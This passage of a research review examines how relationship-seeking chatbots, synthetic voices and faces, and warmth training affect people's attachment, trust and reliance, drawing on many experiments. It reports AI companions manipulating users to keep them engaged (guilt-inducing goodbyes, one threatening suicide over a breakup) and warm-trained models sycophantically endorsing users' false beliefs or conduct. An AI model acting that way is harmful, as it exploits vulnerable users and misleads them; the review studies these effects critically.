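A simpler explanation is that people dislike anyone who gushes soon after meeting them. Kleinert and colleagues made a similar point about strangers who disclose too much. To test this, an experimenter could show the same effusive replies to two groups and tell one of them that a person had written them. If that group disliked the replies just as much, the effusiveness itself would be the problem. If that group didn't dislike them, the problem would be effusiveness from a machine, and the dislike might fade as people got used to machines that talk about their feelings.

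### Four weeks of liking and wanting

In the first conversation, participants found the relationship-seeking models 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth, the gap had narrowed to 4 points. About half of that change came from the relationship-seeking models losing their appeal. Their ratings fell by 0.17 points a session, or some 3 points over the month. The rest came from people getting used to the relationship-avoiding models, whose ratings rose by 0.19 points a session.

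Over the same weeks, sadness at the end of the week's conversations rose by an average of 1.9 points a week, and somewhat faster with more relationship-seeking models. The feeling of being understood fell by 1.7 points a week, also faster with those models. After a month with a relationship-seeking model, people were more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. A single conversation had no detectable effect on this inclination a month later.

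Kirk and colleagues interpret this as a separation of liking from wanting, an idea from addiction research. In *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (2024), Robinson and Berridge recount how they arrived at it. Drugs that block dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, didn't reduce rats' pleasure in sweet tastes, though Berridge had expected them to. Rats that had lost 98% to 99% of the dopamine in the relevant brain areas never ate or pursued any reward of their own accord, but they still licked their lips and made other facial movements of enjoyment when sugar solution entered their mouths. Stimulating the dopamine system made rats pursue food more without seeming to enjoy it more.

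On their theory, repeated drug use makes this system over-reactive in vulnerable people. Things they associate with the drug then trigger bursts of "wanting", even if the drug has stopped giving much pleasure, and this can persist for months or years after they quit. "Wanting" is in quotation marks because it need not be conscious. In one experiment that Robinson and Berridge cite, cocaine users could press one button for a very low dose of cocaine or another for salt water. They insisted that both were placebo, but pressed the cocaine button more.

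By this standard, the evidence of wanting in the chatbot trial is fairly weak. The main measure was agreement with the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week." Most of the rise came in the final week, when the conversations were about to end for good, along with a paid task that most participants said they had enjoyed. The ending can't explain the difference between doses, since everyone's task ended. Sadness at losing something is also closer to withdrawal distress, which Robinson and Berridge argue is not the main problem in addiction. A better test would be how often people open a chatbot without being asked, but the trial couldn't measure this because its timetable was fixed.

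It did include one measure of behaviour. At the end, participants could finish at once or spend unpaid extra time saying goodbye to the AI, and 44% said goodbye. The odds of doing so were about twice as high after a month of conversations as after a single one, but participants were not randomly assigned to the two studies, so the groups may have differed in other ways. Within the month-long trial, people were not reliably more likely to say goodbye to relationship-seeking models than to relationship-avoiding ones, because many also said goodbye to the coldest model. Nearly 16% of those who said goodbye to the coldest model felt more negative towards it afterwards, compared with 2% to 3.5% for the other models.

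People who chose a companion for themselves show stronger signs of attachment. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026) describes surveys in which Replika users expected to mourn the loss of their companion more than that of any other technology they were asked about, though less than the loss of a pet. When the company removed Replika's erotic roleplay feature, users' Reddit posts became sadder, and more so than ChatGPT users' posts did after the change from GPT-4 to GPT-5.

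### One additional case per 23 people

Averages can hide people who react badly, so Kirk and colleagues also fitted a separate trend for each participant's liking and wanting. Both rose for 45% of participants and fell for 18%. Another 14% liked the AI more over time but wanted it less. The remaining 23% wanted it more but liked it less, a pattern the researchers call "decoupled dependency".

The pattern was more common with relationship-seeking models. The researchers report a number needed to harm of 23. This measure from epidemiology is 1 divided by the difference in risk between two groups, so the difference was 1/23, or about 4.3 percentage points. Together with the reported odds ratio of 1.28, this implies that about 21% of people with a relationship-avoiding model showed the pattern, and about 25% of people with a relationship-seeking one. In a group of 23, that is roughly five people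 with a relationship-avoiding model and six with a relationship-seeking one. Most of the people who showed the pattern with a relationship-seeking model would therefore be expected to show it with a relationship-avoiding one too.

The comparison most like real companion use is between people who discussed personal matters with a relationship-seeking model and people who debated policy with a relationship-avoiding one. The number needed to harm was 11. The implied rates of harm are about 27% in the first group and 18% in the second, and this relative increase of half is not small.

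"Dependency" is a strong word for what the researchers measured, though. They classified people by the direction of the two trends, so someone whose liking fell slightly while their sadness rose slightly is in the same category as someone in real trouble. They present the pattern as a signal of dependency forming, and note that severe dependency involves pursuing something despite harm. A review of 12 studies on robots and chatbots reached similarly cautious conclusions. Dolan (2026), in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*, reports that the studies showed meaningful bonds but did not establish true attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction.

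### Whether the relationship does any good

Growing attachment did not seem to bring lasting benefits. Kirk and colleagues measured depression, anxiety, loneliness, social ties and general wellbeing before and after the month, and found no difference between relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding models. The estimated difference in emotional health was zero, give or take 0.05 standard deviations, so they probably didn't miss a sizeable benefit. Relationship-seeking models lifted people's mood slightly right after a conversation, by 2.5 points, but this effect too shrank over the month. People who discussed their personal lives ended up with slightly worse emotional health than those who debated policy.

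These results compare one AI with another, so they can't show whether a month of daily chat is better or worse than doing something else. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) had a more informative control group for that question, which played word games such as Wordle for 21 days.

De Freitas cites his own finding that AI companions relieve loneliness for a while about as well as talking to a stranger does, though the benefit doesn't build up over a week of daily use. He also cites an experiment in which daily texting with a randomly chosen peer reduced loneliness more than daily texting with a companion chatbot. The comparison was uneven, because participants had first met their peers briefly in person, and it is unclear whether the chatbot remembered earlier sessions. The result still counts against the third premise, because the ordinary human helped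 more over repeated contact.

Over longer periods, the main worry is that AI takes the place of people. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI and sent them a second survey about a year later. Sustained companionship predicted less contact with other people, which in turn predicted lower wellbeing. Only 37% answered the second survey. Users had also chosen to use the app themselves, so people whose social lives were already shrinking may have turned to it more.

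A randomised experiment suggests that AI can displace human contact without being charming. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants, some for two weeks and some for one day. The longer break made people slightly less lonely, and they spent more time with others in person. Yet 84% had mostly used AI to get things done, and without it some participants asked other people for help. Making assistants less friendly would not remove this effect, because it comes from their convenience.

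### How the cue gets exaggerated without anyone intending it

An AI can become an irresistible companion without anyone intending it. After a language model has learned from a large body of text, developers usually train it further on people's preferences. People compare replies and pick the one they like better, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the developers adjust the language model so that its replies score higher on those predictions. If people tend to prefer the friendlier of two replies, this training will make the model friendlier. The cuckoo chick's gape presumably evolved in a similar way, since the chicks that foster parents fed best were the ones that survived.

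Kirk and colleagues argue that this process overestimates how much people will value sociability, because raters usually judge a single exchange. In their trial, the relationship-seeking models' advantage in engagement fell from 11 points in the first conversation to 4 in the twentieth. This is a good reason to collect ratings later, but doing so would only weaken the pressure to make models more sociable, because people still found the relationship-seeking models more engaging even after a month.

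The pressure to make a model more sociable should also weaken as it nears the level raters like most, since they give lower scores to a model that goes past it. In 2025 OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that was overly flattering, which suggests that developers can go too far and then pull back.

Kirk and colleagues gave 100 prompts to each of 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, and had GPT-4.1 score the replies for relationship-seeking from 1 to 10. Scores rose by 0.95 points a year. The median model released in 2025 matched their own model at a dose (λ) of 0.28, a little over halfway to +0.5, the most appealing dose they tested. In a similar scoring exercise, raising λ by a full unit added about 2.4 points, so if scores kept rising at the same yearly rate, the median would have reached +0.5 roughly seven months later. This is a rough extrapolation, and the most appealing dose could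 lie anywhere between the ones they tried. The trend also doesn't establish that preference training was responsible, because developers may have chosen friendlier personalities on purpose.

Companies that sell AI companions have a more direct incentive to make people want to keep using them. Preference ratings reward a model for being liked, but an app that earns more when people stay longer or come back more often profits from their wanting to use it, even if they like it less than they once did. De Freitas describes guilt-inducing replies to a goodbye that serve this purpose, and he reports that they kept people engaged for longer.

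*Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (Hiniker, 2026) found similar tactics in diaries and interviews from 16 young adults in romantic relationships with AI companions. The companions coaxed them to keep talking, claimed to need their care and pushed the relationship forward. Some companions started unwanted sexual exchanges, and one threatened suicide when the user suggested breaking up. The sample is too small to show how common this is, and some of these tactics evidently put users off. But a tactic that annoys most users can still be profitable if it keeps enough of the others, so commercial pressure could make companions more sociable than people like best.

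## What a voice or a face does to trust

Almost all the experiments described so far used text, but companies now sell assistants that speak, and some that have a moving face. Voices and faces are useful for testing the fourth premise, that a social response raises trust regardless of reliability, because an experimenter can have a machine speak an answer without changing its wording.

Voice experiments are less useful for testing the third premise, that people respond more strongly to machines than to one another, because most of them only make a machine sound more like an ordinary person. They are closer to showing a gull chick a card model with a naturally coloured bill than to showing it a red rod.

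### The same answers, spoken

*Believing Anthropomorphism* (2024) reports an experiment in which 2,165 American adults asked a mock language model 20 set questions about health, careers, medications, travel and cooking. Everyone got the same prepared answers, but some participants only read them, while others also heard them in a synthetic female voice. Those who heard the voice rated the answers as more accurate. However, they didn't rate the answers as less risky to rely on or the system as more trustworthy overall, and they were just as inclined to check the answers elsewhere.

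The voice also made the system seem more human, and people who thought it more human tended to trust it more. But the voice didn't raise the overall trustworthiness ratings, as it should have if it raised trust by making the system seem human. The two ratings may be correlated because some people give high ratings to everything.

Torre's doctoral thesis, *The impact of voice on trust attributions*, argues that people's ratings of a speaker's trustworthiness don't predict whether they act on that trust. Torre therefore used an investment game, in which a player decides how much money to hand to a partner who may or may not return a good share. In a 2018 experiment of this kind by Torre and colleagues, described in *Believing Anthropomorphism*, people invested more with a synthetic voice that had a standard southern British accent than with voices that had regional accents, but only when the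 partner gave good returns. This is not what the fourth premise predicts. However, investors can see what they get back, while people who ask an assistant for advice often can't tell how good it is.

Schreuter, van der Putten and Lamers (2021), in *Trust Me on This One*, tested how people responded to bad advice. They gave 163 people an online quiz of 20 general-knowledge questions. After each answer, an assistant offered a hint and the participant could answer again. The assistant either expressed vague doubt or gave true but selective facts that could mislead, and it never confirmed an answer or pointed to the correct one. People who read the hints changed 19% of their answers, those who heard a robotic voice changed 23%, and those who heard a recorded human voice changed 30%.

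Only the difference between text and the human voice was statistically significant. It was half a standard deviation, or about two more changed answers per quiz. This is decent evidence that a human voice makes people yield to poor advice more often. However, the count included switches from one wrong answer to another, which don't lower the score. The actor also added an occasional "oh" or "uhm" to sound more human, so hesitant speech may have contributed to the difference.

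An experiment with a robot had a similar result. In *Influence of Robots’ Voice Naturalness on Trust and Compliance* (Becker, Braach and colleagues, 2025), people played Battleship with a robot adviser that repeatedly gave bad advice. They were more likely to follow its advice when it had a natural voice than when it had a mechanical one. The voice had no direct effect on trust, and Becker and colleagues do not call the result over-reliance.

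Anuschka Schmitt, who studies information systems at the London School of Economics, argues that the more lifelike a voice is, the more people overestimate the system behind it. Her argument, described in LSE's *How far should we trust the voice of AI?* (2025), rests on a review of earlier research and real uses. She explains the effect by stimulus generalisation, the tendency to treat a new stimulus like similar, familiar ones, which also underlies the work on pigeons and peak shift. People have spent their lives listening to human voices, so they respond to a human-sounding voice in the same way.

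This would explain why a human-sounding voice has more effect than a robotic one, but not why a machine's voice should have more effect than a person's. Schreuter and colleagues cite a test by Baird and colleagues in which people liked voices more the more human they sounded, with no uncanny-valley dip for nearly human voices. That trend stops at the human voice. We don't know how people would respond to a voice "more human than human", or even what one would sound like.

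### Four weeks with a talking chatbot

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 981 people to use a chatbot for four weeks by text, with a neutral voice or with a more engaging one. They also varied whether the conversations were personal, non-personal or open-ended. Neither the voice nor the type of conversation had a significant effect on loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot or problematic use.

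The first version of the paper, from March 2025, drew different conclusions. It reported that voice chatbots at first seemed to reduce loneliness and dependence compared with text, but that this advantage faded among heavy users, especially with the neutral voice. Anyone who remembers the trial as evidence that voice helps, or that it becomes harmful with heavy use, is probably remembering that version. The revised abstract makes neither claim. Its main finding is that people who chose to use their chatbot more had worse outcomes, whichever type it was. This is only a correlation, and people who were already lonely may have used the chatbot more.

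People who trusted the chatbot more, and found it more socially attractive, were also more dependent on it. But giving the chatbot an engaging voice did not reliably make people more dependent. With roughly 330 people for each kind of chatbot, the trial could still have missed a small effect.

The result doesn't contradict the quiz experiment, because Fang and colleagues didn't measure whether people followed advice. But it suggests that a pleasant voice is a weaker social stimulus than one might think. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, the way a text chatbot wrote clearly affected how understood and connected people felt, so a companion's words may matter more than its voice.

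### Liking one agent and following another

The clearest evidence that people don't necessarily rely more on an AI they like comes from four experiments Sidney Scott-Sharoni ran for her doctorate in psychology, described in Georgia Tech's *AI Shouldn't Try to Be Your Friend* (2025). In the first, participants answered trivia questions, saw an AI agent's answer and decided whether to change their own. The more humanlike they rated the agent, the less often they changed their answers. In the second, a voice agent advised participants on moral questions, such as what to do when a restaurant has undercharged them. They liked the humanlike agent better but listened more to the robotic one.

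The agent people liked better had less influence on them, the opposite of what we would expect if liking an agent were what made people follow it. Anyone who used ratings of liking to predict which agent people would obey more would have been wrong.

Scott-Sharoni explains this by automation bias, here meaning that people see machines as more objective than humans. On this account, a humanlike manner makes the agent more likeable but reduces the authority people grant it as a machine. Which of these affects its influence more could depend on the task and on how good people think machines are at it.

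Her third experiment used the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other but both do better if both cooperate. People who played against a humanlike agent cooperated less as the game went on, while those who played against a robotic agent cooperated at a steady rate. Scott-Sharoni had predicted that people would retaliate against a humanlike agent that didn't cooperate. If that is what happened, they were responding to it socially, as Nass's participants did, but the response was resentment.

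The final experiment simulated a self-driving car. Participants did not consistently obey either kind of agent, but the humanlike one was again less effective.

These findings seem to conflict with those of Schreuter and colleagues, who also used trivia questions and found that the human voice changed more answers. The trivia result from Georgia Tech depends on participants' own ratings of how human the agent seemed, and people who give high ratings may differ in other ways, such as how carefully they judge. Schreuter and colleagues assigned the voices at random, which is stronger evidence of a voice's effect. Their assistant also hinted and raised doubts, while Scott-Sharoni's showed its answer. People may defer to a machine when it gives an answer but respond more to a human tone when the assistant hints or raises doubts.

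The experiments show that people can like one agent more but rely more on another, which doesn't mean that humanlike agents are safer. Georgia Tech gives no figures for how often people followed each agent, and doesn't say when the agents were wrong. If the robotic agent gave bad advice, the people who followed it trusted the agent too much. People can also trust a machine too much without liking it, as the crew of the Royal Majesty apparently did with their faulty navigation system.

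### Voices on the telephone and at work

Outside the laboratory, humanlike speech does change what people do. Xu, Dai and Yan (2026), in *Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design*, ran a field experiment with 11,000 truck drivers on a Chinese freight platform, where a voice chatbot contacted drivers about loads. Telling drivers it was a chatbot lowered the response rate by about 11%. Adding interjections and filler words to its speech increased the response rate, the length of conversations and drivers' intention to accept an order by 5.6% to 26.9%, depending on the outcome.

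Humanlike speech, such as a few "ums", also offset some of the damage done by disclosure. That matters for companion chatbots, because their users know they are talking to an AI, and in the experiments on written comfort the word "AI" took away much of the machine's advantage. Xu and colleagues think that greater trust probably explains the effect, but a driver who says more may only be less inclined to hang up. The study shows that humanlike speech changed drivers' behaviour, but it can't show overtrust, because accepting a load that pays well is not a mistake and drivers had no wrong answer to accept.

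*The Sound of Persuasion*, a telephone experiment on politics, found a much smaller effect. Researchers had 4,300 people talk live with AI agents that tried to change their views on a political topic. The agents all used the same prompt, but each was randomly given a male or a female voice. Overall, the two voices were equally persuasive. Female voices were less persuasive when they argued for positions that clash with stereotypes about women, while male voices faced no such penalty.

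The experiment had no text condition, so it can't show whether speaking makes an AI more persuasive. Its results fit the earlier evidence that political persuasion depends mostly on what the AI says. They also show that a voice does more than make an AI seem human. It triggers prejudices that plain text may not, and in this experiment those prejudices made the AI less convincing.

The most direct work on calibration is *Voice Modality, Engagement, and Trust Calibration in Human-AI Co-Creation* (Shi and Xue, 2026), which compared ways of working with an AI on tasks with definite rules. In the pilot study, voice significantly lowered the quality of what people produced. The gap between how much people trusted the AI and how much trust was warranted was also wider with voice, as expected, but this difference could be chance. People who spoke gave the AI more fragmented instructions and thought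 less deliberately about the task. Expertise seemed to protect them somewhat, though this result was equally tentative.

Shi and Xue suggest that speaking feels so easy that people skip the careful thought typing requires, and that this ease makes them feel they have already thought. If they are right, talking to an AI could lead people to overtrust it even if they don't like its voice, so replacing a charming voice with a dull one wouldn't help. Making people write down what they want, or read the result before accepting it, might help more.

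### Faces that look more real than photographs

Research on faces compares the artificial cue with the natural one, which most of the voice experiments do not. Researchers can show people a synthetic face and a photograph of a real one and ask the same question about each.

*Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces* cites studies in which people judged synthetic faces more trustworthy than real ones, and others in which they judged synthetic faces to be real more often than they did real faces. Psychologists call the second effect AI hyperrealism. The faces came from generative adversarial networks, in which one program produces faces and another tries to distinguish them from photographs. The first improves until the second has trouble telling them apart.

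Miller and colleagues, who named the effect, think it arises because synthetic faces look more average, more familiar and less memorable than real ones. If so, the comparison with the red rod fails, because the rod was unlike any gull's bill, whereas these faces are near the middle of the human range. A generator can produce near-average faces consistently, while real faces differ from the average by varying amounts. That would give synthetic faces an advantage over most human faces, but a limited one, because a face can only get so close to the average.

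Hyperrealism may also depend on how the face was made. Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues (2026), in *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*, showed 172 young adults 20 photographs and 20 faces from Adobe Firefly, which uses a different technique called diffusion. Participants judged the photographs to be real more often than the synthetic faces, the reverse of hyperrealism. They had first studied a few labelled examples, which may have helped. Other newer images are harder to spot. Kramer, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs*, found that people could not pick out the fake even when they knew the face.

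The same 172 people listened to recordings of human speakers and to cloned voices, which copy a particular person's way of speaking. They told the two apart better than chance, though people who did well with faces did not reliably do well with voices. They were more likely to be right about a face when they felt confident, but their confidence about a voice was unrelated to their accuracy. People therefore have little reason to trust their own certainty that a caller is human.

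The evidence for hyperreal voices is mixed. *The role of prompt, voice, and personality factors*, a study of AI-generated mindfulness exercises, found that people often took unlabelled AI voices for human, but cites earlier research in which AI and real voices seemed equally realistic. It suggests that a calm synthetic voice may sound especially convincing when the task calls for calm. The best voice may depend on the task, so one that seems perfect for meditation could sound odd when reading a fire warning.

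Smiles are a better candidate for exaggeration. In *Human perception of AI-generated post-treatment orthodontic facial images*, people rated AI-enhanced pictures of orthodontic results at 69.2 for attractiveness, against 53.9 for pictures of real results, and 63.2% thought the enhanced pictures were real. The artificial cue scored higher than the genuine one on the quality orthodontists try to produce. But these are ratings of pictures, and finding a smile attractive is very different from believing what the person says. Even in the studies where synthetic faces seemed more trustworthy, people judged only strangers' faces, not advice from them.

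### Assistants with talking heads

The evidence that a face makes people trust a speaking assistant more is mixed. An older experiment by Gong, cited in *Believing Anthropomorphism*, found that people trusted a computer more when it had a more humanlike face. *Investigating AI in Peer Support via Multi-Module System-Driven Embodied Conversational Agents* (2025) compared AI agents that had a virtual body with voice-only agents in spoken conversations. Trust averaged 7.5 out of 10 for the voice alone and 7.05 for the virtual human. Ratings of effectiveness differed more, at 8.15 and 7.2. These are plain averages of ratings that varied a good deal, so they show no sign that the body helped but do not prove that it did harm.

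Making the face more personal can backfire. *Would You Rely on an Eerie Agent?* (2025), a review of research on the uncanny valley and trust, describes an experiment by Weisman and Peña in which 228 people heard a pitch for or against AI. Each heard it from a talking head with their own face, a talking head with a stranger's face, or a voice alone. The copy of the participant's face seemed eerier than the other two. Weisman and Peña measured trust by asking how far people felt they could trust AI-generated messages, not by recording whom they followed.

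People may trust even an appealing avatar less when they have more to lose. In *A Feasibility Study on Usability and Trust among Population Groups* (2025), people who watched videos of a medical avatar trusted it less when they imagined being the patient than when they imagined being the patient's relative. Nobody talked to the avatar, so their trust ratings reflect first impressions, and someone who relied on it for months might feel differently.

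### What an experiment on overtrust would need

To show that a voice or face causes overtrust, researchers would have to give people the same good and bad advice, word for word, with and without the voice or face, and record how often they follow each kind. The table compares the main studies with that standard.

| Study | Cue | What the researchers measured | Whether the system was right |
|---|---|---|---|
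| *Believing Anthropomorphism* | Speech added to text | Stated trust | Same answers for everyone, with no comparison of right and wrong |
| Schreuter and colleagues | Text, robotic voice or human voice | Reliance | Never pointed to the right answer |
| Becker and colleagues | Natural or mechanical voice | Reliance and trust | Repeatedly wrong |
| Fang and colleagues | Text, neutral voice or engaging voice | Loneliness, social contact, dependence and problematic use | Not part of the test |
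| Georgia Tech | Humanlike or robotic agent | Liking and reliance | No figures given |
| Xu and colleagues | Filler words, and disclosure | Responses and intention to accept work | No right answer |
| *The Sound of Persuasion* | Male or female voice | Change of opinion | No single right answer |
| Shi and Xue | Voice | Quality of work and trust calibration | Trust compared with what was warranted, in a pilot |
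| Ivory and colleagues | Synthetic faces and voices | Whether people thought them real | No advice |
| *Human perception of AI-generated post-treatment orthodontic facial images* | AI-enhanced smiles | Attractiveness, and whether people thought them real | No advice |
| *Investigating AI in Peer Support via Multi-Module System-Driven Embodied Conversational Agents* | Virtual human or voice alone | Stated trust | No right answer |
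| *A Feasibility Study on Usability and Trust among Population Groups* | Medical avatar | Stated trust | Not part of the test |

None of these studies has the whole design. Schreuter et al. and Becker et al. come closest because they recorded what people did with bad advice, but without good advice for comparison, a change in behaviour is hard to interpret.

Suppose, for simplicity, that every changed answer in the quiz experiment meant someone had followed wrong advice. The human voice then raised the rate of following wrong advice from 19% to 30%. Suppose also that people who read the hints would have followed good advice 60% of the time. If the voice only loosened people's criterion for following advice, sensitivity would stay at 1.12 and the rate for good advice would rise to about 72%, by the same signal detection formulas as before. If the rate for good advice stayed at 60%, sensitivity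 would fall to 0.78.

With an assistant that is right 80 times in 100, the looser criterion would lead people to accept about ten more correct answers and two more wrong ones, while the loss of sensitivity would add only the two wrong ones. The quiz experiment can't distinguish a voice that helps people on balance from one that only misleads them.

The full design is feasible, since researchers already use it for other cues. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people to judge used-car prices with advice from an AI that combined photographs and specifications. Some participants could see whether the photographs and the specifications led the AI to the same conclusion. The researchers set the AI to be right 75% of the time whether or not the two agreed, so agreement didn't indicate better advice. People still followed the advice more when they saw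 agreement, and they got no better at telling good advice from bad. Replacing the sign of agreement with a human voice would properly test whether the voice has the same effect.

Such a test would also need to show people the correct answers. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports four experiments on whether people adjust to an adviser's record over repeated conversations. People adjusted when they learned the correct answers. Without that feedback, a model that had been wrong on every earlier question persuaded them as well as one that had always been right. If people can't tell a good assistant from a bad one to begin with, an experiment can't show that a voice makes them worse at it, however seductive the voice is. The test would reveal more by comparing how quickly people who can see the mistakes lose trust in a warm human voice and in plain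 text.

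## What warmth and flattery do to trust and to accuracy

Overtrust can grow because the user comes to trust the system more, or because the system becomes less reliable while the user's trust stays the same. An experimenter who gives everyone the same answers, spoken or written, can only detect a change in trust. But in a real chatbot, one model produces both the manner and the answers, so training that changes the manner can change the answers too.

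### Making five models warmer

In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (*Nature*, 2026), Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher trained five language models to write more warmly. They define warmth as the degree to which a model's output leads users to infer good intentions. To create the training data, they had GPT-4o rewrite ChatGPT's replies from 1,617 real conversations in a caring, informal style, with instructions to keep the facts unchanged. They then trained each model to imitate the rewritten replies.

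The original and warm models answered questions with known answers, covering general trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. The medical questions came from exams and were reworded so that the user seemed to be asking about a relative. The original models got between 4% and 35% wrong, depending on the task. After warmth training, error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points on the medical questions, 8.4 on misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The average rise, after adjusting for differences between models and tasks, was 7.43 points.

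Warm models' errors tend to sound kind. The Oxford Internet Institute's plain-language summary of the study, *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), gives the example of a user who asks whether coughing can prevent a heart attack. Most models call this a hoax, but a warmer one might reply that it is "fascinating how it can sometimes provide relief".

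Ibrahim and colleagues then added personal remarks to the same questions. The gap between the warm and original models widened to 11.9 points when the user sounded sad and narrowed to 5.24 when the user expressed admiration for the model. To test sycophancy, which here means agreeing with a user's belief whether or not it is correct, they had the user suggest a wrong answer, such as "I think the answer is London" for the capital of France. The warm models' error rate was then 11 points higher than the originals', and 12.1 points higher when the user also expressed an emotion. Someone who already believes the wrong answer has little reason to question a reply that confirms it.

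One possible explanation is that people who write warmly also tend to soften bad news and avoid contradicting each other. A model that learns the style from human writing may pick up these habits too. Ibrahim and colleagues propose this hypothesis but did not test it directly.

The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of broad knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest model lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. They also refused harmful requests about as often. A developer who ran only those tests would probably conclude that the warmth was harmless.

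### How an average of 7 points becomes "10 to 30"

The abstract of the *Nature* paper reports error rates 10 to 30 points higher for warm models, but that range describes the worse cases, and the average increase is 7.43 points. The preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025), breaks down the results for five models and 18 ways of putting the question, or 90 combinations. The gap between warm and original models runs from a quarter of a point, for Llama-8b on plain questions, to 27.5 points, for Qwen-32b when a sad user states a false belief. It exceeds 10 points in about a third of the combinations, nearly all of which involve Qwen-32b or Mistral-Small.

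GPT-4o, the most accurate of the five, lost only 2 to 8 points, but its error rate on plain questions still rose by about half, from about 8% to about 12%. On questions without a false belief, the gap was larger with sad users than on plain questions for three models, but smaller for GPT-4o and Mistral-Small. All five models are now old, so these results don't show how much accuracy a current model would lose.

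### Whether warmth or the training data is to blame

Further training of any kind can damage a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on a cold version of the same conversations, with terse and neutral replies. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. According to the preprint, they made the cold replies by removing the warmth from the warm ones, so if GPT-4o had introduced factual mistakes while adding warmth, the cold models would probably have learned them too. The warm models also gave shorter answers, but their error rate still rose by 6.99 points after the researchers adjusted for length.

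Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* that the missing comparison is with a model trained on the same kind of conversations in their original tone. They trained three small models on 15,870 conversations from the same source, once with the original replies and once with warm rewrites. The table averages their results on trivia, common misconceptions and medical questions.

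| Model | Before training | After neutral training | After warm training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66% | 62% | 60% |
| Qwen3-8B | 67% | 62% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (small version) | 63% | 54% | 58% |

Neutral training did about as much damage as warm training. Shi and colleagues think the damage came from a mismatch between the long, varied chats in the training data and the short factual questions in the tests. When they used 4,803 training examples that resembled the tests, warm training lowered scores by no more than 3 points on any of these three kinds of question.

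This is a strong reply for small models. It less clearly explains the *Nature* result, because the cold models there were much larger, were trained on about a tenth as many conversations, and mostly kept their accuracy. But cold isn't neutral, and training a model to be terse might make it answer factual questions more directly, which could have hidden some general damage from the training.

Some of Shi and colleagues' own results also count against warmth. One of their tests checks whether a model under pressure contradicts the answers it gives without pressure. With the matched training data, the warm models scored 9 to 23 points lower than before training. They also scored 7 to 29 points lower than models trained to be warm only with users who needed emotional support, and direct, firm or professional otherwise. The prompting results hint at the same problem. Instructing GPT-4o-mini to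 be warm in every reply lowered its trivia score from 73% to 62%, which training data cannot explain because no training was involved. An instruction to be warm about feelings and direct about facts avoided the loss. But prompts had erratic effects, and the always-warm one raised a Llama model's score on mathematical word problems from 39% to 65%.

The experiments are less informative about sycophancy. Before any extra training, the three small models already gave the sycophantic answer more than 93% of the time on the test that Shi and colleagues used, so warmth could hardly raise the rate.

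Warmth can therefore make a model less accurate, but how much depends on how developers produce the warmth and whether they apply it everywhere. Cheung and Yang (2026), in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, similarly found that choosing different training conversations reduced another side effect of warmth training, greater compliance with harmful requests. A careful developer could probably avoid much of the damage, but a small company that makes a companion by training an open model on friendly chat, roughly as Ibrahim and colleagues did, may not.

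### Greetings, praise and emojis

The other question is whether warmth makes people trust a model more. Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang tested this with 407 British participants in *Personalized to Persuade*. Participants read about a fictional city planning a flood barrier, for which experts had recommended a budget to cover the risks. They approved or rejected the budget and rated their confidence in the experts from 0 to 100. Then they questioned an AI assistant that argued that the experts had exaggerated, and decided again.

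Every assistant used the same arguments. The warm versions added a few emojis and a greeting that praised the question, such as "Great question". Some warm and some neutral versions also explained the arguments in terms of the participant's job, studies or hobbies.

The plain assistant, with neither warmth nor personal references, was the most persuasive. Adding either one alone made participants' confidence in the experts fall by about 7 points less. Adding both made it fall by 3.6 points less, a difference that could be chance. The researchers detected no difference between the versions in participants' decisions. After the conversation, between 54% and 60% of those who had first approved the budget rejected it. Warmth had no detectable effect on trust either.

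Yazan and colleagues suggest that people judging a flood budget cared about competence, and that emojis and praise may have made the assistant seem less competent or too eager to persuade. This would fit the Georgia Tech experiments, in which people liked a humanlike agent but listened more to a robotic one. But the finding that warmth reduced persuasion is fragile, because it was no longer significant after the researchers adjusted for the length and readability of the answers, although these had changed along with the style.

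The result still fits poorly with the fourth premise, that a strong social response raises trust regardless of reliability. Many people followed the assistant, but its warmth was not the reason. However, the test of warmth was narrow. Participants rated even the neutral assistants as fairly warm, at 4.49 on a seven-point scale, and a smiling emoji is a much weaker social cue than a companion that remembers someone's bad week. An earlier web-search experiment by the same team found that warmth made people slightly more likely to accept answers, mainly when they were uncertain. The budget question also had no right answer, so the high rate of switching shows that the AI influenced people but not that they trusted it too much.

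### Being agreed with

Flattery goes further than a friendly greeting when it affects what the model says about the user's views or conduct. Users of AI companions may often get both warmth and flattery, as they did with Kirk and colleagues' friendlier models.

In a 2026 study in *Science*, Cheng and colleagues examined how often AI endorses what people have done. The Decoder, a technology news site, describes one of their cases, in which someone asked whether it had been all right to hang their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The most popular reply on Reddit explained that the lack of bins meant visitors should take their rubbish home. GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable" and the lack of bins unfortunate.

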